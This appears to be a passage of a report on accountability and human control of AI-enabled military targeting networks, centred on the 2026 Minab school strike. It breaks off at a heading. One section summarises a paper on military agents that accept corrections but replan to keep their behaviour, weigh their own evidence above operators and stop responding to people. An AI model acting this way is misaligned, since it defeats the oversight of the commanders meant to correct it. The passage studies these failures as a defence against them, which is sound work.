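Counts of the dead differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media have said 168. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, also reports at least 157 dead, and at least 95 wounded. The lower figure is better supported because it comes from later and more careful counts.

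The US military investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two officials who said investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible, contradicting President Trump, who had blamed Iran. In May the head of Central Command said the full inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). But a CNN report carried by KEYT found that Central Command had received the independent investigators' findings in April. An official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

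Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

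### Human error, missing links or too much trust in software

Without an official report, the public has to rely on press accounts whose sources are mostly anonymous. Albergotti's appeared in March and the Los Angeles Times report in June. Bloomberg published a further investigation in September, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises.

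| Account | What went wrong | The part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti, March | People missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Probably none, because the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets |
| Los Angeles Times, June | The 2019 note sat in a tool with no link to the target database, and later reviews did not correct the entry | Not established, though some experts think automated checks would reduce such errors |
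| Bloomberg, September | Records still called the site a military facility, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess it, partly because of staff cuts | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much |

These accounts contradict each other less than their headlines suggest. People created the wrong label and failed to correct it, and Maven could then have read the label and put the building on the list for the first day. The accounts do disagree about whether AI was involved at all. In March, officials also told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, in a story the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Bloomberg's later account deserves more weight on this point because its sources took part in the internal review.

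Albergotti writes that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. That is plausible for software that compares satellite images or searches the internet, but software that reads an old record will repeat any errors in it. Just Security warns that a tool like Maven may have given the old label "a false aura of analytical confidence".

Old imagery does not fully explain the failure either. The New York Times reported that the images were seven years old, which dates them to about 2019. By then the school had been separate from the base for about three years, so the images should have shown the fence and the new entrances.

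The missing link between the analyst's tool and the target database probably mattered a great deal. If the note had reached the database and someone had acted on it, the school would have come off the list. But the staff who reviewed the building several times did not act on it, and a link might only have delivered the note to a queue that nobody read.

Other links in the same chain worked very well, carrying the wrong label from the DIA to Central Command and reportedly into Maven, which cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The label had done no harm for about a decade because nobody was attacking the base. When the war began, the network was much better at passing on old records than corrections to them.

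A slower process could have made the same mistake, as the Belgrade bombing shows. An intelligence officer had time to raise doubts about the target before the attack, but the warning failed to stop it. Slowing the process helps by giving people a chance to object, but the database still has to be correct.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is sensible if the new checks use information from outside the target database, rather than having a second model read the same DIA label. Some experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times an automatic comparison with Google Maps, which would provide such outside information.

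### Tracing an error through a chain of AI agents

The Minab investigators could interview the people involved, but when a chain of AI agents fails, investigators mostly have the messages the agents exchanged. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could identify the agent at fault from such records. The researchers collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

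Their definition of "responsible" relies on a counterfactual, a question about what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A step is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(same run with that step corrected) = 0

If a run has several decisive steps, the benchmark blames the earliest.

The best method named the right agent in about 54 percent of failures and the exact step in about 14 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Models were better at naming the agent when they read the whole log at once, and better at finding the step when they worked through it one message at a time. Accuracy fell as the logs got longer, so it may be even lower in a headquarters whose agents run all day.

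Later work improved on this considerably. In *Abduct, Act, Predict*, West and colleagues (2025) had the model judge whether correcting a suspect step would have saved the task. On the same benchmark, their method found the exact step in 47 percent of failures in automatically generated systems and 29 percent in hand-built ones, compared with 17 and 12 percent for the baseline. *AgenTracer* (2025) planted errors in successful runs and replayed failed runs with corrections, which produced many failures with a known cause. A small model trained on these examples beat much larger general-purpose models. All these figures date from 2025, and current models can probably do better.

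The definition is harder to improve. In Minab, a correct database entry in 2016, a response to the 2019 note or a proper check in February 2026 would each have saved the school, so all three steps were decisive. Under the rule that picks the earliest decisive step, the blame would fall on whoever failed to update the entry around 2016, and on nobody who planned the strike. That is useful to an engineer who wants to fix an error at its source, but it would be a strange way for a court to assign responsibility.

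The test can also miss errors when either one alone would have caused the failure. Suppose that two databases both wrongly labelled the school as a naval facility, and that planners would have struck it on the basis of either label. Correcting only one label would not have prevented the strike, so neither error counts as decisive, even though both needed correcting. Joined systems often copy records from each other, so this situation is probably common.

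### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Investigators may trace a failure to a faulty part without finding anyone who deserves blame. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the "problem of many hands" to computers in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). When many people contribute to a harmful result, each may have done or known too little to seem responsible for the whole.

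The Minab strike involved many people. The analyst wrote a note but may have had no authority to change the database. DIA staff maintained an old system whose replacement was late. Targeting officers relied on the DIA, lawyers relied on the targeting officers, and the commander relied on all of them. Senior officials had also removed some of the people most likely to object. Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and that Hegseth's department eliminated their positions.

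Each new link in a network can add another organisation whose staff can reasonably say that they relied on somebody else. To keep people accountable, Nissenbaum proposed remedies including clearer standards of care and strict liability, under which a producer must pay for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove negligence.

The responsibility gap is a different problem, in which there may be no suitable person to blame at all. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued roughly as follows:

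1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person can foresee and control its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for that behaviour.

Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He argued that just war requires that someone can be held responsible for deaths. But he thought blaming the programmer or the commander for a choice the machine made would be unfair, and blaming the machine would be meaningless because nobody can punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

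Both arguments are weakest where they infer that a commander who could not foresee an act is not responsible for it. A commander who uses a weapon known to be unpredictable still controls the decision to use it. Similarly, if a driver takes a car with bad brakes onto the road and crashes, people hold the driver responsible even though nobody could have predicted where the crash would happen. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, but it remains when a commander tested the system properly, had good grounds to trust it and was unlucky.

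The known facts about Minab do not suggest a gap of this kind. People wrote the label, the error was easy to discover, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The difficulty is that so many people were involved. Agent networks could produce both problems at once, because an agent may act in a way no one could foresee, and many people may each have had some chance to stop it.

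### Legal responsibility without a faulty component

Under the rule of command responsibility, commanders can be held liable for crimes by their forces without anyone having to trace a software fault. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under his or her effective control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control the forces properly, and the commander knew or should have known about them but did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The United States is not a party to the treaty but accepts much of the underlying law as custom.

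The rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Just Security argues that the Minab strike probably falls short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, which requires intent and knowledge. If nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school, nobody intentionally attacked a school, and there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander must answer.

A UN fact-finding mission was harsher, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike the same day, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that the school was clearly identifiable. This does not by itself establish that the planners knew the building was a school, because they could have hit their intended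 target while being wrong about what it was. Some courts have accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so the dispute may depend on how obvious the school would have been if the planners had looked.

American military law offers a more practical way to hold someone responsible. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a prosecutor can establish dereliction of duty by proving that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school, but must still tie the failure to a particular person, which brings back the problem of many hands. The article also covers only service members, so it would not apply to civilian DIA staff or a software contractor.

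Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they exceed their orders. If a strike broke a rule that bound the state, a claimant does not need to know whether an analyst, a database or an AI model made the mistake.

It is harder to say whether an accident breaks a rule. Crootof points out that a state bears no responsibility without a wrongful act, and that neither international nor domestic law provides a remedy for accidental harm to civilians. Just Security's analysis finds this gap narrower, because the law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The United States holds that a reasonable belief in good faith satisfies its obligations. That defence looks weak for a building that had been a school for about ten years and had its own website.

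The main weakness of state responsibility is that it is hard to enforce. The UN mission's report is not binding, and the US government did not answer the mission's requests in June for information and meetings. States sometimes pay anyway. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting liability. The families did not have to prove which of the competing explanations for the Vincennes crew's mistake was right, but they waited almost eight years for the settlement.

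Crootof proposes formal ways to compensate civilians for accidents in war. This is a good answer to the responsibility gap because payment would not depend on finding a guilty person or a broken part. It would also give the military a financial reason to find the cause of an accident. But payment would not satisfy people who want someone punished, and a rich state might come to treat it as a running cost.

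### Malfunction, intrusion or order

A state usually sees only the effects of what another state's network does. If a missile crosses the border, its flight looks the same whether a commander ordered the launch, the software malfunctioned, or an intruder sent the command.

On March 9, 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan without killing anyone. India said two days later that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. In August it dismissed three air force officers and blamed the launch on departures from standard procedure. The two explanations may be compatible, but the first attributes the launch to equipment and the second to people. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and did not get one. The incident did not escalate, perhaps because a single unarmed missile launched outside a crisis did not look like the start of a war.

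Intruders can mislead the victim about who is attacking. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq. The intruders turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

Apologies may do little to settle the matter, because a state that attacked on purpose has reason to apologise too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise:

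odds of accident after evidence = odds before × P(evidence if accident) / P(evidence if ordered)

Suppose one of the ten air-defence sites in the invented country fires a missile across the border, and the neighbour at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If the country would apologise after 95 percent of accidents and 80 percent of attacks, an apology raises the neighbour's estimate of an accident only from 50 to 54 percent. Letting the neighbour's officers inspect the launcher would be much stronger evidence. If the country would allow this after 60 percent of accidents but only 10 percent of attacks, its permission alone would raise the estimate from 50 to 86 percent.

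Joining the systems makes a neighbouring country's inspection of a launch site less useful. Officers at a site outside the network might find a broken switch, but at a networked site they may find a working launcher that received a valid command to fire. A commander's order, a fault in the shared model or an intruder with a stolen account could each have produced that command. To find out which, the neighbour would need access to the rest of the network, which no government would want to give a rival.

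After the strike on the school in Minab, outsiders could work out what had hit it and who had fired, despite the US president's denial. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within about a week that accurate guided munitions had hit the site, which ruled out stray weapons. Fragments and video pointed to Tomahawks, and the United States is the only country in the war known to operate them. But outsiders could not work out what the planners believed about the building, and Iran had no reason to give the planners the benefit of the doubt.

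### How far logs can help

A log is a record of what a system did and when. In a joined network, a useful log would include the model version, the data the model received, what the user saw, and who approved each action. The early NGC2 prototype kept no log of what users did, so investigators would have had very little evidence after a failure.

Logs are most helpful for finding a technical cause, since they let investigators replay the events. Replays of language models need care because the same input can produce different answers. If a model recommends a strike in 30 percent of replays with the original report and in 5 percent with a corrected one, the error in the report made that recommendation six times as likely, but nobody can be sure that it caused the original recommendation.

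A log is also limited to the systems that write to it. Maven's log for Minab might show only that the software read the label correctly. It would not contain the analyst's note, which never arrived, or any record of the missing connection. Investigators have to look outside the network for information that should have been in it.

Investigators deciding who is responsible can use a log to check whether an officer saw a warning and how long the officer had to consider it. That could protect someone who had ten seconds to approve a target, or expose someone who ignored the evidence. But relying on logs makes it easier to blame the last person to click, because the click is recorded with a name and a time. A targeting log does not record the decision to cut the staff who might have checked the school, so investigators also need budgets, staffing decisions and the warnings that senior officials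 received.

Logs are least useful for reassuring another state, because the government that owns a log can edit it, and sharing the complete version would reveal how its forces work. Engineers can make later changes detectable by giving each entry a digital fingerprint that depends on all the entries before it. If a neutral party holds copies of the fingerprints from before the incident, a rival can verify that nobody has rewritten the log since. The rival still cannot tell whether the original entries were accurate or complete. An intruder's command would appear under the name of the officer whose account was stolen, and an order given by telephone would not appear.

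## Human control of an AI-enabled command network

People can influence what a network does before and during a failure by approving its actions, supervising them or stopping them. Approval, which military writers often call "human in the loop", means that the system does not act until a person agrees. Supervision, which they often call "human on the loop", means that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Stopping means ending an action, or a whole class of actions, that would otherwise continue.

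In the invented country with ten air-defence sites, the crew of an unconnected site approves every shot, while the crew in the automated network only supervises. Neither crew can necessarily stop the network, because switching off one launcher leaves the shared model running at the other nine sites.

### What the rules require

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 popularised it in 2013. The original point was that someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing anything else, does not control what follows. Many governments have since adopted the phrase without agreeing on what makes control meaningful.

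The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018):

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the moral reasons that matter to the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** Investigators can trace the outcome back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and accepted responsibility for it.

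Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet both, if its makers and its captain understood it and it held fire when they would have wanted it to. An attack can fail the tracking condition even if an officer approved it. The strike on the school in Minab failed it because the presence of children was an overwhelming reason not to attack but did not affect the process that chose the building.

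The US standard calls for human judgment rather than human control. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level varies with the weapon and the setting.

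Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol 100 square kilometres for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it finds. The commander has judged the area, the time and the type of target. Such broad input may satisfy the directive, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026). A strict version of meaningful human control would require someone to assess each radar before the drone attacked it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, it matters whether the drone would hold back from a radar parked beside a hospital, and whether anyone knew before launch what it would do.

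The tracking condition requires a weapon to respond to the relevant reasons. Its main advantage is that it is harder to satisfy with a signature, but it is also much harder to audit. A procurement officer can easily confirm that a system has an approval button, but nobody can list every reason a weapon ought to respond to, and the condition does not specify how reliably the weapon must respond.

The American directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell on September 3, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) pointed out that the 2023 text requires weapons to work within geographic limits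 and to allow termination, and he asked how a hurried rewrite would keep such protections. The Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft that would put the "appropriate levels" standard into law and add "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair of an expert group told delegates that the group had agreed in September on a text requiring human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the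 text. The final version omits predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which are close to what an operator needs to know and what the tracing condition requires. The chair's summary still includes a requirement that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects.

After an all-night session that ended on November 21, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. States will instead "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Russia had argued in September that each state should choose its own forms of control.

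Both sets of rules mainly concern weapons, while Maven recommends targets to people. A missile aimed with its help may have very little autonomy. CSIS proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That seems right for a joined network, because the decisive error may happen several organisations away from the launcher.

Under any of these standards, a person controls a network only if they know its state, have enough time to decide, have the authority to act on the decision, and have a workable way to carry on after stopping it.

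### Knowing what the system is doing

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile flying at the battery's radar, and the Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

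The crew also had little to check the software against. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through another battery's radio. They had no wider picture of the airspace, and such a picture might have made a returning British aircraft easy to recognise.

On April 2, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre writes that a commander ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready. The commander thought a person still had to approve the shot, but the crew was only supervising the system.

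The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in a 2005 report. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriots were therefore using a largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board also found that people wrongly assumed that air-defence systems routinely shared and matched their data. It wrote that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone". It recommended more operator involvement, better identification and better links.

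John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the Patriot for decades, put more weight on the crews' training and how the Army had divided the work. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that the Army automated control functions without considering what kind of job this left for people. Crews learned drills and learned to trust the system, but they had little practice in recognising when it was wrong, which was now their most important task. Hawley also doubts that people can watch a mostly reliable machine for hours and then intervene expertly within seconds.

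The Patriot shootdowns are good evidence that a badly connected system can be hard to control, and they support the case for a single display. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, making that case for Maven, which he calls "a single visualization tool". If an officer has a minute to decide, finding the data on several screens may take all of it, while a single map lets the officer use that minute to judge the data. A headquarters that sees the same map can also warn a crew that is about to make a mistake, which nobody could easily do for the battery in Kuwait.

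A display that combines several sources probably improves control on most days. But when the sources disagree, the officer needs to see the original reports, as NORAD's duty officers did. If an object looks like a missile on radar but the air operations schedule suggests it is a returning Tornado jet, a good display shows both pieces of information.

Officers also need to know how far to trust each label. The Brennan Center cites a report that in 2024, Maven's algorithms correctly identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Current models are probably better, but if accuracy still depends on the weather, the display needs to show officers when a label is less reliable.

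### Targets per day and minutes per target

Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Maven and Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war against Iran. They cite Pentagon data for 13,000 strikes over 38 days and the book *Project Maven* for the figure of 5,000 targets in a single day. The table assumes a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each target or strike and works an eight-hour shift.

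| | Number a day | One every | Review time | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 333 hours | 42 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 114 hours | 15 |
| Highest reported rate | 5,000 | 17 seconds | 1,667 hours | 209 |

The 86-second figure does not measure how long someone had to consider each target, because many reviewers can work at once and staff can examine fixed sites long before a war begins. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes a planning process in which intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets.

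Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That may describe what happened, but the staffing figures do not show that it was unavoidable. Forty-two reviewers is a small staff for an air campaign of this size. Even 209 is only about a tenth of the targeting cell that the Army compared with the 18th Airborne Corps. Having three people independently check each of 5,000 targets a day would take 625 reviewers, which would be expensive but possible for the United States.

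Problems begin when a command uses the software both to find more targets and to cut staff. A cell of 20 people working eight hours each could spend an average of 9.6 minutes on each of 1,000 targets if they did nothing else, but less than two minutes on each of 5,000. Moving targets are a separate difficulty, because a launcher may drive away before a 20-minute review ends, however many reviewers there are.

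Reviewers can miss every error even when there are enough of them and they have enough time. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 targets have outdated records, and nothing in the records shows that they are outdated. Three reviewers who read the same database will miss all ten after a combined 1,000 hours of work. One reviewer who compares each record with recent images and public information, and catches 80 percent of the errors, will miss two after 333 hours. It therefore matters what information the reviewers in the Iran campaign had that did not come from the database or from Maven, which Central Command has not published.

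A separate calculation applies when people supervise machines that act by themselves. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, who study teams of people and robots, describe "fan-out", the number of machines one person can handle, in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005):

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person must spend on it before moving to the next. If a surveillance drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can supervise 9/1 + 1 = 10 drones.

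Ten is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that no two drones ever need attention at the same time. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting for their operator. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and did not notice that a drone needed them. If each drone waits two minutes for its one minute of attention, the same person can supervise only 9/(1 + 2) + 1 = 4 drones.

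Networked machines are also more likely to need help at the same time. Ten drones that rely on the same faulty map may all call their operator at once, and if each answer takes a minute, the last drone will wait nine minutes. An attack also produces many requests at once. If each air-defence site can work alone for only 30 seconds and each decision takes another 30, one officer can supervise two sites. A network that one person can run on a quiet day may need five people in an emergency, when there is no time to find more staff.

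### Reviewers who agree too easily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task, some with a computerised aid and some with instruments alone. When the aid missed an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

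Experience only partly protects people against over-trusting automation. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional airline pilots received a false warning of an engine fire that their other instruments did not confirm. All of them shut the engine down. Afterwards, many remembered seeing other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries made a military decision. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If military officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could make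 their judgment worse. But the participants were members of the public, and no lives or careers depended on their answers.

Military officers may start out more sceptical. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges, reported in *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) that officers could distrust AI-enabled weapons and still support their use. Survey answers are weak evidence of how the same officers would act when a commander is waiting for them to review 40 targets.

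Reports from Gaza describe something closer to those conditions. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender, mostly confirming that the person was a man. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The Brennan Center cites media investigations that found that analysts did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets, partly because they were under intense pressure to approve them quickly. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of the London think tank Chatham House has the same concern about American targeting, where approval could become "a mere formality".

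Changing the order of the work is more promising than telling people to be careful, which does little. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before they relied on an AI system, for example by requiring their own answer first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing the system's explanation did, although participants liked them less. A targeting officer could similarly record what a building appears to be before seeing Maven's label. This would add perhaps a minute to a 20-minute review and leave a record of how often the officer and the software disagreed. Approvals alone are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who approves 1,000 recommendations in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped looking.

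### Who may stop the network, and what is left when they do

If the crew at the fourth of the ten air-defence sites realises that the model is labelling airliners as bombers, it can block its own launcher. But only someone with authority over the whole network can protect airliners near the other nine sites. The crew would have to reach that person, explain the fault and be believed, possibly within a minute. Formally giving a general that authority doesn't ensure that the crew can do this in time.

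The supplier of a military AI model might be the first to discover a fault in it. NSPM-11 prevents an AI company from withdrawing a deployed model from military use on its own, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. There is a good reason for this, since a company that could switch off a headquarters' software in the middle of a battle would have a power that most citizens would rather leave with their government. But the supplier may also understand the fault better than anyone in the military, so the restriction is much easier to defend if companies must report dangerous defects at once to an officer who can suspend the model the same day.

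A new command can make authority less clear, at least for a while. According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs under one four-star headquarters, and wants it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces. If regional commanders use those forces, someone will have to decide whether the command that supplied a faulty model or the command using it in combat has authority over it.

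Even someone with undisputed authority may hesitate, because stopping has a cost. Let p be the probability that a suspected fault is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent if it is, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose H is 100. If stopping the system only removes a program that labels aircraft, and the crew can label them by eye and by radio for an hour, C might be 5. The officer should then stop the program once they think the chance of a fault is above 5 percent. If the same system also carries the network's communications and tells trucks where to deliver ammunition, C might be 60. The officer should then wait until they think the chance is above 60 percent, even though the fault is just as dangerous.

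An off switch can therefore work and still give people little control. Each job that the Pentagon adds to Maven, such as managing supply chains, makes switching it off more disruptive, unless staff can shut down one function without the rest. People also lose their skill with manual methods when they stop using them. The soldiers who kept whiteboard maps while learning to use NGC2 had a better fallback than they may have in five years, when fewer of them will remember how to run a battle from a whiteboard.

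An enemy can exploit this dependence in two ways. It can corrupt the data so that the system does harm while its users depend on it too much to switch it off. It can also make a working system look corrupted, which may persuade its users to switch it off. In either case, a force that has practised operating without the system would lose much less.

Stopping the network can be dangerous, since an air-defence network that stops during an attack lets missiles through. Switching off the network also does not by itself recall missiles already in flight.

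### Agents that acknowledge an order and carry on

AI agents add another difficulty because they interpret orders and make new plans when corrected. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways people could lose control of military agents.

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | The agent understands an order differently from the officer who gave it |
| Correction absorption | The agent accepts a correction but replans so that its behaviour barely changes |
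| Belief resistance | The agent gives its own accumulated evidence more weight than the operator's judgment |
| Commitment irreversibility | Many small, authorised steps add up to something nobody can undo |
| State divergence | After a long operation, the operator's idea of what the agent is doing is out of date |
| Cascade severance | Agents react defensively to one another until the whole group stops responding to people |

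Interpretive and state divergence are failures of knowledge. The commander near Karbala experienced something like state divergence with a much simpler machine. Correction absorption is the most troubling failure for anyone who relies on supervision. The operator knows that something is wrong, has the authority to correct it and corrects it in time. The agent acknowledges the order, so the operator moves on to the next problem.

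Sahoo proposes scoring control continuously instead of asking only whether a person is in the loop. Six measures, each between 0 and 1, correspond to the six failures, and the overall score is the lowest of them. For correction absorption, the measure starts from a simple ratio:

correction impact = actual change in behaviour / intended change in behaviour

When the overall score falls below 0.6, software outside the agent restricts it to reversible actions. Below 0.2, the agent has to enter a predefined safe state.

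An invented mission illustrates the method. Eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false sensor data about a valuable target. Three treat the data as real, and the overall score drops from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells all the drones to ignore the target, but one shifts only 40 percent of its sensor time away from it. The score falls to 0.58 and the restrictions begin. The commander then resets the drone's assessment of the target, and control recovers.

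Using the lowest measure is sensible. At the worst moment the six measures average 0.78, and a score that high would have left the drones free to take irreversible actions. But the result depends heavily on the measurements. The coherence measure stays at a perfect 1.0 while one of the group's eight members largely ignores an order. In a real headquarters, someone would also have to put numbers on what an officer meant and how much behaviour should have changed, and officers do not usually give orders in numerical form.

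No experiment supports the scenario, so it does not indicate how often military agents would behave this way. The list is still useful to testers, who could give an agent a harmless correction and check whether its behaviour changed. Sahoo recommends doing this during missions too, with small test corrections that the agent cannot distinguish from ordinary orders.

Sahoo's answer to belief resistance is the most debatable part. An agent must flag its disagreement and show its evidence, but then defer to an explicit human override unless a built-in safety rule forbids it. Deferring is right when an enemy has deceived the agent. But on the Vincennes, the ship's system was right that the airliner was climbing, and the crew was wrong. An agent would have been correct to resist the crew's belief, yet its resistance would have lowered its control score.

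An override ordering the agent to hold fire should take effect at once, regardless of the agent's assessment, but an override ordering it to fire at something it identifies as an airliner could require a second officer to review the evidence first. This review would take time that a ship under attack might not have, so commanders would need to decide before a mission which weapons and situations require it.

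## Joining military, intelligence and police systems, and who then controls them

People can keep full control of a network and still use it for a purpose that nobody approved when they built it. In the invented country, the border police gave the air-defence network their camera feeds so that crews could spot low-flying drones. The same cameras record number plates. If a minister later wants to know whose cars were parked near a demonstration, someone with an account can run a search without installing anything or persuading the border police to help.

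Armies, intelligence services and police work under different rules because they do different things to people. Soldiers may kill enemy fighters without a trial. Intelligence officers may collect information secretly, but in many countries they cannot arrest anyone. Police can make arrests, but they generally need grounds for suspicion, which they may have to defend in court. Keeping these institutions separate has given people some protection, because an officer who wanted another agency's file had to ask for it, give a reason and sometimes accept a refusal. When agencies share data directly, that step disappears unless engineers build it into the software.

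People have died because of the same friction. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) describes how the CIA knew by early 2000 that one suspected al-Qaeda member had a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. The two men were not put on a watchlist until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later they helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. This is a strong argument for passing on warnings about named suspects, but a much weaker one for a common database of everybody's movements.

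### Xinjiang's joint platform

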